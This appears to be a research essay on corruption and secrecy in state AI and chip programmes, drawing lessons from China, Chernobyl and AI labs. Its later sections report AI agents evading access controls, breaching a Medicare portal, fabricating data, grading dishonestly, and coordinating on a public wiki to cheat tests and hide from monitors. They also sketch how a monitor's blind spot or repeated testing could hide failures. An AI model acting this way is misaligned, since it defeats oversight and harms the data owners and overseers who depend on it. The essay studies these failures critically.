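*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models' judgement of research proposals by asking them to predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. It used 92 pairs on which the researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, although both were among the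 leading models on general tests of AI agents.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. TasteVal is stronger here because it scores what happened in the experiments. Before the experts in TASTE discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements they held with strong confidence. If honest specialists disagree this often about which proposal is better, a director can fund a friend's project and nobody can easily show that the choice was corrupt.

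Discussion improved agreement in this test, where participants had little reason to cheat. In the Chinese academies, hometown favouritism appeared only in the round where fellows met in person. A corrupt laboratory may therefore do better with written, anonymous assessments, although it would lose some of the benefit of experts discussing their disagreements.

Money can also replace stolen chips more easily than it can make up for poorly chosen researchers. In TasteVal, a researcher with half the skill needs twice as long on the same machine. More machines allow more experiments at once, but they do not give the researcher more rounds to learn from the results. If a minister's favourite chooses the wrong problem, running experiments efficiently will not correct that choice.

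This protection for human judgement may not last. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the efficiency of the best models on their tasks has doubled every three months since December 2025. Judging whether a gain on a test will matter in real use is harder. ronbodkin predicts that AI will surpass the top human experts by June 2027 if models learn that kind of judgement as fast as the easier kind, and by February 2029 if they learn it much more slowly. The forecast is speculative, and the 20-month difference comes entirely from an assumption about how fast models will learn a skill that nobody measures well.

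A director could still ignore the AI's advice. Managers who choose people for loyalty can also choose proposals for loyalty, however the AI ranks them. AI would reduce favouritism at the top only if the government made AI recommendations hard to overrule, which would create other problems.

### What siloing would cost an AI laboratory

There is no good public measurement of how much siloing, the AI industry's word for compartmentalisation, slows an AI company down. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner mentions a 10% slowdown, but only as an example. He argues that a single company might refuse to accept it for fear of losing to its competitors, but that the country would be better off if every company accepted it. He thinks it is better to work at 90% speed and keep a lead than to work at full speed and have everything stolen.

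A 10% slowdown would delay a two-year programme by 2.4 months. That delay would be very worthwhile if siloing protected methods equivalent to having ten times as much compute, or about 20 months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. It would be much less worthwhile if rivals could soon discover the methods themselves, or if spies got them anyway.

Aschenbrenner thinks siloing is practical because only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough, although in 2024 thousands had access to the most important secrets. He points to trading firms that have kept their advantage even though, he had heard, an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. But a trading firm can succeed with a few separate strategies, whereas a frontier model combines the work of many teams. A change by one team can spoil another's results, and the teams need to talk to find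 out why.

His full proposal goes well beyond keeping teams apart. Researchers would work in sealed, secure rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. The approval rule could slow research especially now that agents do so much of the work, because an agent can't keep running experiments overnight if each one has to wait for officials to approve it in the morning.

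## What state AI and chip programmes show so far

A Chinese government project in Shenzhen already works under rules much like those Aschenbrenner wants for AI laboratories. Its engineers are trying to copy the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the circuits of the most advanced chips, including those that train frontier models. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

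### The secret chip-machine project

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) cites unnamed people who knew the project as saying that the team finished a prototype in early 2025. It filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019.

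Former ASML engineers built the prototype. One of them received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues inside the facility who were also using aliases. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes for the project. It isolates its own teams from one another, so they do not know what the others are working on. Staff in its semiconductor teams often sleep at work during the week.

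Reuters' sources do not blame these rules for the project's difficulties, though people in isolated teams may not know how much time the isolation wastes. The main problem is that the researchers cannot get precision optics like those the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML. Export controls also stop them from buying many other parts openly. Secrecy helps them get around these controls, because intermediary companies can hide who is buying the parts. Aliases also make it harder for ASML to find out which of its former employees are helping a competitor. As in the Soviet biological weapons programme, some of the secrecy is necessary because other governments want to stop the work.

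The project's managers seem to have understood that drawings and spare parts are not enough. They recruited people with years of experience at ASML, and the government offered signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000) to hire chip experts from abroad. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they get a bonus when they succeed. A reassembled component is harder to fake than a progress report, which should limit misreporting in that part of the work.

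James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that the machine had still made no chips by August 2026. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, has since shown a separate prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the prototype's performance is far below what a chip factory needs and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, says that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity about prototypes can attract more money. This is a reason to discount public announcements, but we can infer little from it about what the Shenzhen engineers report to their superiors in private.

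China has got further with an older kind of lithography, deep ultraviolet (DUV). In July 2026 a state-owned company called Aishengna began producing an advanced type of DUV machine, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The company has no website and has published nothing about its work. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. The Chinese machines still needed testing and were not nearly as good as ASML's.

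Chinese firms do much worse in lithography than in other chip-making equipment, such as the machines that etch silicon or deposit thin layers on it. General corruption in China cannot explain this gap. Lithography's greater difficulty and its dependence on foreign optics explain it better. Corruption could still be doing more damage in lithography, since small faults ruin complicated machines more easily, but neither James nor Reuters reports any theft or bribery in these projects.

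### Corruption in the chip fund

The best-documented corruption in Chinese chip policy is in its financing. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund") started in 2014 to make the country less dependent on foreign chips. Its first round was worth 138.7 billion yuan ($20.2 billion), with 67% going to chip manufacturing, according to TechNode (2022).

In the summer of 2022, investigators confirmed that they were looking into at least six current and former executives of the fund and its management company, as Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022) reports. The executives included Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, who had run the management company for its first six years. When the Communist Party later expelled Lu, the results of the investigations into Ding and two others were still secret, according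 to the South China Morning Post.

In a related case in May 2025, a court gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which Chinese courts usually reduce to life in prison. Unigroup was a large chip company whose subsidiary UNISOC had received money from the fund. Among other things, Zhao had helped an associate's company buy property too cheaply (Cui, 2025, *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement*). Unigroup had defaulted on its debts in 2020 after borrowing heavily to expand. Bad investments can bankrupt a company without any crime, so Zhao's conviction does not prove that corruption caused the collapse.

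The government continued to back the fund, starting a third round worth $47.5 billion in 2024 (Lim, *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*, 2024). By February 2026, the fund was selling some of its shares in chip companies because its early investments had matured (Caixin, *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature*, 2026). It had also helped finance SMIC, now one of China's leading chipmakers.

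In *National Industrial Investment Fund and Enterprise Value*, Luo, Song and Xie compared companies before and after the fund invested in them, with other chip companies as a control group. They found that the fund's investment significantly raised a company's value. The money made it easier for the companies to finance themselves, and the fund's involvement gave investors confidence. But shares can also rise because investors expect the government to rescue a company, so a higher value does not mean that the company makes better chips.

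Outsiders most need to know whether bribes changed which companies got the money. The country lost some money if executives took bribes from companies they would have chosen anyway, but it may have lost years of progress if they turned down better engineers. The South China Morning Post notes that the authorities released few details in 2022, and it compares the possible scale of the scandal with the Hanxin affair of 2006, when China's first home-grown computer chip turned out to be a fake. Hanxin is a much clearer example of corruption ruining a technical project, because the lie was about the technology itself.

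### The shortage of good chips

Chinese AI developers are short of compute mainly because they cannot get enough good chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

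They found that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model in operation. Together these can do as much work as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Each 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.5 times. If each of Horinger's chips were a B200, it would have about a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity. Weaker chips therefore account for a factor of about 3.5 in the gap between the two sites, and having fewer chips accounts for a further factor of about four.

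Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's weaker chips to American export controls. The controls also limit how many chips Huawei can make, partly by restricting its access to high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need to move data to the processor quickly. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will be able to supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

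These gaps are much larger than anything ordinary theft would cause. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, the formula from the previous section gives a delay of about 23 months for a project with only 7% of the leader's compute. Losing a tenth of its chips to theft would delay a project by about one month. Horinger is one site, and Chinese companies can use several, so 23 months is not an estimate of how far behind China is. But the comparison shows how easily someone could mistake the effect of export controls for the effect of corruption.

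Some illegal trade has increased China's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's AI compute. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Huawei says its employees own it, so Horinger is not a government data centre, but a state-run project in China would face the same shortage. The company also built quickly. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

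### Data centres that stood empty

Much of China's new computing capacity was idle while its AI companies were short of chips. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises an investigation by Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review, who cited Chinese news reports that up to 80% of new computing resources were unused. The central government had encouraged local officials to build fast. By the end of 2024, more than 500 projects had been announced and at least 150 had been finished, according to TechRadar.

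Many of the centres were in the wrong places, and their owners had expected demand for rented chips to keep growing. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* blames speculation, the lack of a joined-up network and competition between local governments. Neither secrecy nor theft is important in these accounts. Local officials announced the projects publicly, and they could please their superiors by opening a data centre whether or not anyone used it. The firms that filed low-value patents to meet official targets responded to a similar incentive.

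The 80% figure is also a poor guide to 2026. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) says that China has both high vacancy rates and a shortage of AI capacity. The industry grew by renting space to many small customers, while AI companies want large sites built for them. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, now occupies about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. Around Horinger, about 76% of server racks were occupied, though the chips in an occupied rack can be doing very little.

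Everlyn and her co-authors work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on Chinese data centres and so has a commercial reason to say that earlier estimates were wrong. But they base their figures on more than 1,000 individual sites and explain how both complaints could be true.

The state's construction of data centres has also helped private companies. State-owned telecoms companies still own a third of China's data-centre capacity. In a July 2026 analysis, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the top US cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese technology firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. It suggests this may be partly because Chinese firms rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own. If so, the government wasted money on empty buildings but also spared its AI companies some of the cost of infrastructure.

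### Purges in the armed forces

The corruption charges in China's armed forces are much more serious, and they extend to the people who buy weapons. Since 2023 the leadership has removed senior officers, defence ministers and heads of arms companies. In May 2026 a military court gave two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, suspended death sentences. These were the heaviest penalties for senior military officials since Xi Jinping began his anti-corruption campaign more than a decade ago, according to JURIST's *China military court hands down suspended death sentence to former defense ministers* (2026).

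In July 2026 the party expelled Ma Xingrui, a rocket scientist who had run the country's main state space contractor before he went into politics. In September it expelled Zhang Youxia, the most senior general under Xi, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff department. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the official announcement, accuses both generals of taking bribes to help people get promoted. If the accusation is true, the bribery probably harmed the armed forces more than plain theft would have.

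Courts have given exact sums in several cases from the defence industry:

| Person | Former post | Sentence | Sum involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He Wenzhong** | Deputy general manager of a state electronics group | Suspended death sentence, July 2025 | Over 289 million yuan |
| **Tan Ruisong** | Chairman of the state aircraft maker AVIC | Suspended death sentence, March 2026 | Over 700 million yuan |
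| **Zhang Jianhua** | Deputy director of the defence-industry regulator | 10 years in prison, August 2026 | Over 55 million yuan |

These cases come from Cao (2025), in *Former tech group deputy manager sentenced for bribery in Hebei*, Yang (2026), in *Ex-AVIC chairman handed suspended death sentence*, and AsiaOne's *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026). The three sums total a little over 1 billion yuan, less than 0.1% of China's official defence budget for a single year, and Zhang Jianhua collected his share over 17 years. But the damage could be far larger than the bribes, because a small bribe can lead an official to buy a very expensive weapon that does not work.

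There is some evidence that corruption has damaged Chinese military programmes. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that US intelligence blamed corruption for missiles filled with water instead of fuel and for silos with lids that did not open properly. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, and the US government has not published its evidence. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military said more cautiously that corruption may have disrupted progress towards China's modernisation goals for 2027.

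The purges have also slowed arms purchases. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the arms revenues of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10% in 2024, while the world total rose. It linked the fall to officials postponing or cancelling contracts after corruption allegations. Some of the delay could be worthwhile, since a cancelled contract may have been a bad one. The figures cover weapons in general, so they do not show what happened to purchases of military AI.

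It is hard to tell how much of the campaign is about corruption. Xinhua's statement accuses Zhang Youxia and Liu of disloyalty and forming cliques as well as taking bribes. AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026) notes that Xi had demanded both honesty and complete loyalty from the top officers. A leader who wants to remove a rival in a system where bribery is common can usually find a real crime to charge him with. The number of convictions therefore depends partly on whom the leader distrusts, so outsiders cannot use it to tell whether corruption is rising or falling. The purges may reduce bribery, but they also give honest officers a reason to hide bad news.

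### Private companies with a state customer

The private companies that build China's leading models have much less money than their American competitors. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of China by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that an authoritarian government can help facial-recognition companies innovate. They matched records of local unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition software. After unrest, local authorities bought more of this software, and places that bought more had less unrest later. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Both the government and the companies therefore had a reason to continue.

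This is strong evidence against the idea that autocracy always holds AI back. But facial recognition suits the arrangement unusually well. The police have huge amounts of video that the companies need for training, and the police can see whether the software recognises a face. The companies were also outside the government and competed for its contracts. A state-run project building a general-purpose model would have a less clearly defined task and might have no competitors.

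American officials give a different reason for the strength of Chinese models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

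One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies' recent progress depends partly on access that American companies could restrict, which matters for judging a future state-run project. But the companies still need good engineers to turn another model's outputs into a competitive product. The accusation also concerns private firms, so it isn't evidence of whether officials would do this work better or worse.

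### Russia and the United States

Russia's government relies heavily on Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank, for AI. Sberbank helped write the national AI strategy of 2019 and later built GigaChat, a Russian language model. The country has not produced a frontier model, but corruption is not the only possible explanation. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions have cut off legal supplies of the best chips, and many technical workers have left.

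The war in Ukraine set back Russian AI by breaking up Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to local investors for about $5.4 billion. The parent kept several foreign businesses and a team of engineers, renamed itself Nebius, and now rents out AI computing power to Western companies. Russia lost these engineers because of the war and the resulting sanctions, so their departure is not evidence that corruption weakened its AI.

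The US government mostly buys its AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon's best-known procurement failure in this field is JEDI, a ten-year cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, which the armed forces wanted partly for AI. The Pentagon invited bids in 2018 and chose Microsoft in 2019. Amazon sued, claiming that President Trump had interfered because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and divided a replacement among four companies at the end of 2022, more than four years after inviting bids.

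The Defense Department's inspector general investigated the JEDI cloud contract in 2020. He found that a former official had lied about discussing a job with Amazon, but that this had not affected the choice of supplier. He could not determine whether the White House had applied pressure, because government lawyers told witnesses not to answer questions about it. Nobody proved that corruption had decided the contract, and most of the delay came from lawsuits, which are allowed partly to stop officials from favouring a supplier. A government with fewer legal checks could have moved much faster, but its officials could also have given the contract to a friend more easily.

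Military AI has caused recruitment problems too. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and Google quietly joined as a contractor. When the work became widely known inside the company in 2018, thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Other contractors, including the data company Palantir, kept working on the project.

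## Accidents and false reports when a project is corrupt or secret

Corruption and secrecy can make a project less likely to build a dangerous AI system but more likely to cause a catastrophe if it does. To compare the two effects, let p be the chance that a project reaches dangerous capability within some period, and h the chance of a catastrophe if it does. The chance of a catastrophe is then p × h.

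Suppose that for an honest, open project p is 0.4 and h is 0.1, so the overall risk is 4%. If corruption halves p to 0.2 and changes nothing else, the risk falls to 2%. But if it also raises h to 0.25, the risk is 5%. In general, the risk rises whenever h grows by a larger factor than p shrinks. If p halves, for example, the risk rises only if h more than doubles. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured p or h for any AI project.

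Some disasters don't require a frontier model. For example, a government could put a mediocre model in charge of an electricity grid. Suppose equally serious disasters of this kind add one percentage point to the honest project's risk and three to the corrupt project's. Then even if h stays at 0.1, both projects have a total risk of 5%.

Different kinds of corruption also affect p and h differently. Officials who steal chips lower p a little and may not change h. Faking capability results lowers p more, because colleagues build on the false results. But faking safety results can raise h without changing p, because a model can be very capable without having been honestly tested for danger. Superiors are also less likely to catch faked safety results, because a benchmark that exposes a weak model may not expose a dangerous one.

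### The fault in the Chernobyl reactor

The Soviet nuclear power industry had this problem. Its RBMK reactors produced a lot of electricity, which planners could easily measure, but their emergency shutdown system had a dangerous fault. On 26 April 1986 one of these reactors exploded at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine.

A reactor keeps running because uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, and those neutrons split more atoms. Operators slow the reaction by lowering control rods that absorb neutrons. In an RBMK, the rods moved through channels filled with water, which also absorbed some neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water.

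When operators raised a rod all the way, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When they lowered the rod, the graphite pushed this water out before its neutron-absorbing part arrived. For a few seconds the bottom of the core absorbed fewer neutrons, so power there could rise. Engineers call this the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

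The effect did little harm if many rods were already partly inserted, because their absorbing ends started working at once. But during a test that night, the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods. The reactor was also unstable in this state. If its power rose, more of the cooling water boiled, and because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the power rose further. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. Other types of reactor took two to four seconds, according to the Chernobyl plant's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*. An operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40 a.m., and seconds later the power surged out of control.

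The standard account of the causes is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, by a group of safety experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency. The group thinks the insertion of the control rods was probably decisive, though it says nobody may ever know for certain. It also criticises the operators for changing the procedure on the spot and running the test at 200 megawatts when they could not reach the planned 700.

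### Ten years of warnings

The first RBMK reactor, at the Leningrad plant, had a serious accident on 30 November 1975. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct it mainly from memoirs. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down. After a shutdown, xenon builds up in the core and absorbs neutrons, which makes a quick restart difficult. The staff restarted the reactor anyway, breaking the rules by withdrawing nearly all the control rods, because a long shutdown would have reduced electricity output and probably cost them their bonuses. Only a small part of the core became active again, and it overheated. A fuel channel burst and released radioactive material over the surrounding area, and the people who lived there were not warned.

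The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that made nuclear weapons. That ministry investigated the accident itself and would not show its files to the Energy Ministry, which was preparing to run the same kind of reactor at Chernobyl. Vitalii Borets, a Chernobyl engineer training at Leningrad, went to read the control-room log the next day. The plant's director had forbidden staff to share this information with Energy Ministry employees. The official explanation was a factory defect in the channel. Within about two days of the accident, before the inquiry had begun, the government gave final approval for Chernobyl's second pair of reactors, one of which later exploded.

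Several of these details come from comments that one engineer posted online decades later, so they may be wrong. But the IAEA group confirms the most important point, that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

The Leningrad investigators understood the problem fairly well. In May 1976 they reported that the danger from steam was unsolved and that the reactor needed a faster shutdown system. According to research that Yusov and colleagues cite, the designers made some changes, adding control rods and requiring at least 15 to remain in the core.

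The Chernobyl operators knew about the 15-rod minimum but not the main reason for it. They thought it helped keep the power even across the core, and did not realise that going below it could turn the emergency shutdown into a hazard. People under pressure are much more likely to break a safety rule when they have never heard about the accident that led to it. The operators also could not easily check the rod count, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

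In late 1983, engineers measured the positive scram effect directly while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also found it while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded two and a half years later. The organisation responsible for the reactor's physics called the effect extremely dangerous and said a fuller analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

The chief designer told all the RBMK plants about the effect. He said he would change the design and limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but he did neither. A partial remedy, which inserted extra short rods from below during a shutdown, had existed as a design since 1977, but most of the reactors never got it. The IAEA group says people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

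### Was secrecy to blame?

The best-known case against Soviet secrecy is Shlyakhter and Wilson's *Chernobyl*, whose subtitle calls the accident the inevitable result of secrecy. They argue that an industry that hides its accidents can learn only from its own mistakes. They cite Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, who testified that he had not known about earlier accidents at reactors of the same type.

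This argument is persuasive about the operators. If they had known what happened at Leningrad, they would have had good reason to stop the test when so few rods were left in the core. But it does not explain why the fault was still there in 1986. The designer knew about it, and so did the managers of every plant with an RBMK, according to Chernobyl NPP. Any of them could have pressed for the changes without telling the public or a foreign government anything.

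The Soviet industry also ignored warnings that were not secret. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in the United States partly melted down, and the American industry made major changes to training and safety procedures. Soviet nuclear leaders announced that such an accident was "impossible under socialism".

The IAEA group blames the lack of independent review and a Soviet regulator too weak to resist demands for more electricity. Chernobyl NPP adds that the Soviet Union spent less than a tenth as much as the United States on establishing that its nuclear plants were safe. Such low spending reflects a shortage of money or a decision to spend it elsewhere, and could have caused trouble in an open country too. None of these accounts describes bribery or theft as a cause. The closest thing to corruption is the misreporting of the Leningrad accident as a factory defect.

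Secrecy did keep out the people most likely to insist on a repair. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts gave foreign scientists data on the accident but did not mention the positive scram effect. Some analysts who tried to reproduce the explosion found it hard to match the speed of the power surge with boiling alone, so they proposed that the control rods had added to it. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987. If foreign engineers could find the fault that quickly with limited data, a permanent outside reviewer could probably have found it before 1986, and would have had less reason to let the designer forget about it.

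Calling the accident inevitable therefore overstates the case. A firm limit on withdrawing the control rods might have prevented it even if the Soviet Union had been just as secretive. Secrecy made operators more likely to trigger the fault and made it less likely that anyone would force the designer to fix it. Pressure for output and a weak regulator also allowed him to leave it unfixed.

### Hiding an accident after it happens

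Concealment can also increase the number of people an accident hurts. Officials did not tell the people of Kiev about the Chernobyl explosion for several days. Shlyakhter and Wilson report that in early May 1986, the authorities in south-eastern Belarus stopped private appeals to keep children from drinking milk, saying the appeals might cause panic. Radioactive iodine passes into milk and collects in the thyroid, and many children from the contaminated areas later developed thyroid cancer.

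Valerii Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, told Wilson that it was important not to confuse the public with something the experts did not yet understand. He was sincere, and panic can do harm, but the government kept hiding information long after the first confusion. It gave foreign experts at the Vienna meeting a report that it declared secret inside the Soviet Union. Someone also removed about six pages on contamination north-east of Chernobyl before the foreign experts saw the report.

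The official explanation of Chernobyl protected the people who could have prevented the accident. A government commission had recognised the reactor's design faults by May 1986, but the public heard only that the plant's managers had made serious errors. The IAEA group relied heavily on the Soviet account in its first report and did not correct that report until 1992.

The Soviet government had done something similar after anthrax leaked from a military biological facility in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, in April 1979. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military was responsible. The truth would have exposed the illegal weapons programme. But a family that believed the meat story would throw away its meat and have no reason to think that anyone who had been outdoors on a particular day needed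 urgent treatment. This case is evidence about what secrecy does after an accident, but it does not show that secrecy caused the leak.

### How an AI project could hide a failed test

A fault much like the reactor's could occur in an AI laboratory. Suppose testers discover that the program monitoring an AI agent misses some of the agent's attempts to break the rules, but only during long tasks with little human supervision. The fault doesn't make the agent less useful, so most people in the project would never notice it. Repairing the monitor would mean missing a deadline, so the director could tell the ministries using the agent to avoid such tasks, promise a repair, and never make it.

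Repeating a test until it gives a good score works for safety tests too. A dangerous model that fails a test 70% of the time has about an 83% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

Even when testers are honest, their warnings have to reach someone who can act. Suppose a warning has to pass through four managers. If each manager passes on 80% of the warnings he receives, about 41% reach the top. If fear of punishment lowers this to 50%, only about 6% do. Each manager may think he is just sparing his superior unconfirmed bad news, as the admiral who kept the A-12's cost problems out of a briefing may have thought. A direct channel from the testers to the leadership would avoid most of this loss, as long as the leaders do not punish people for using it.

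Another problem is that compartmentalisation would give people safety rules without the reasons for them. A team that is forbidden to give an agent a certain kind of access, without knowing why, will be tempted to make an exception when it is in a hurry. The people who know the reason may not be allowed to explain it. The Manhattan Project had the same problem with the uranium stores at Oak Ridge.

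Leaders who hear only good news may then use a system for work it cannot do. Saddam Hussein heard that Iraq was about to have nuclear weapons when it was not, and the Soviet leadership did not know what its own arsenal cost. A defence minister with equally bad information could let an unreliable model choose targets, or could give it control of air defences and have fewer people check its decisions. Either mistake could kill many people, even if the model were far behind the frontier.

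### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Private AI companies also have accidents and are slow to report them. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI systems doing things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June, but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that six cases published in September included attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data.

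One agent looking for public statistics got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The second AI system that OpenAI used to grade the agent's work did not consistently mark this behaviour as wrong. In a case from 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

A bad grader can do more harm than a corrupt building inspector, because developers use grades to train the model. If the grader rewards an answer that the model got by cheating, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sees reason to believe this happened with OpenAI's agents before some of them attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July. So a laboratory can get false results, and even train its models to produce them, even if all its staff are honest.

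The best record of a delay in reporting comes from Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| What was happening | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
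| OpenAI had recorded it but had not told Australia | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The responsible agency had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. It then sent its warning to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One of its senior executives then appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

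OpenAI had also kept quiet about an incident in which its agents used a little-visited German wiki as a message board for about two months. The agents exchanged tips there on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them not to talk about it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

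Outside scrutiny of the company was limited. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited three researchers from two nonprofits to investigate, but limited them to a few days in its offices and roughly one week of events. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI has also signed a voluntary code with reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity incidents and fifteen for serious harm, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*.

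A secret state-run project would probably face even less scrutiny. Independent researchers found the wiki messages because the messages were public. Employees who talked to Reuters risked only their jobs, and a foreign parliament could question an OpenAI executive. In a classified project, an employee who spoke to a journalist could go to prison, and the government could refuse to answer questions from abroad. If the project published no incident reports, outsiders could not tell whether it had no incidents, had failed to look for them, or had hidden them.

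But a secret laboratory might have prevented these accidents. The agents reached the Medicare portal and the German wiki because they had internet access, and OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The sealed data centres that Aschenbrenner proposes would have had this protection from the start. A project can isolate its computers, which lowers h, without forbidding its staff to discuss failures, which raises h. However, officials who want one of these measures will often want both.

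### Could a weak state-run project still be safer?

One reply is that a bad enough project will never build anything dangerous, however careless it is. A large enough fall in p does outweigh any rise in h, because h cannot be more than 1. If h is 0.1 for a careful project, it can rise at most tenfold, so a fall of more than 90% in p always reduces the risk from dangerous capability.

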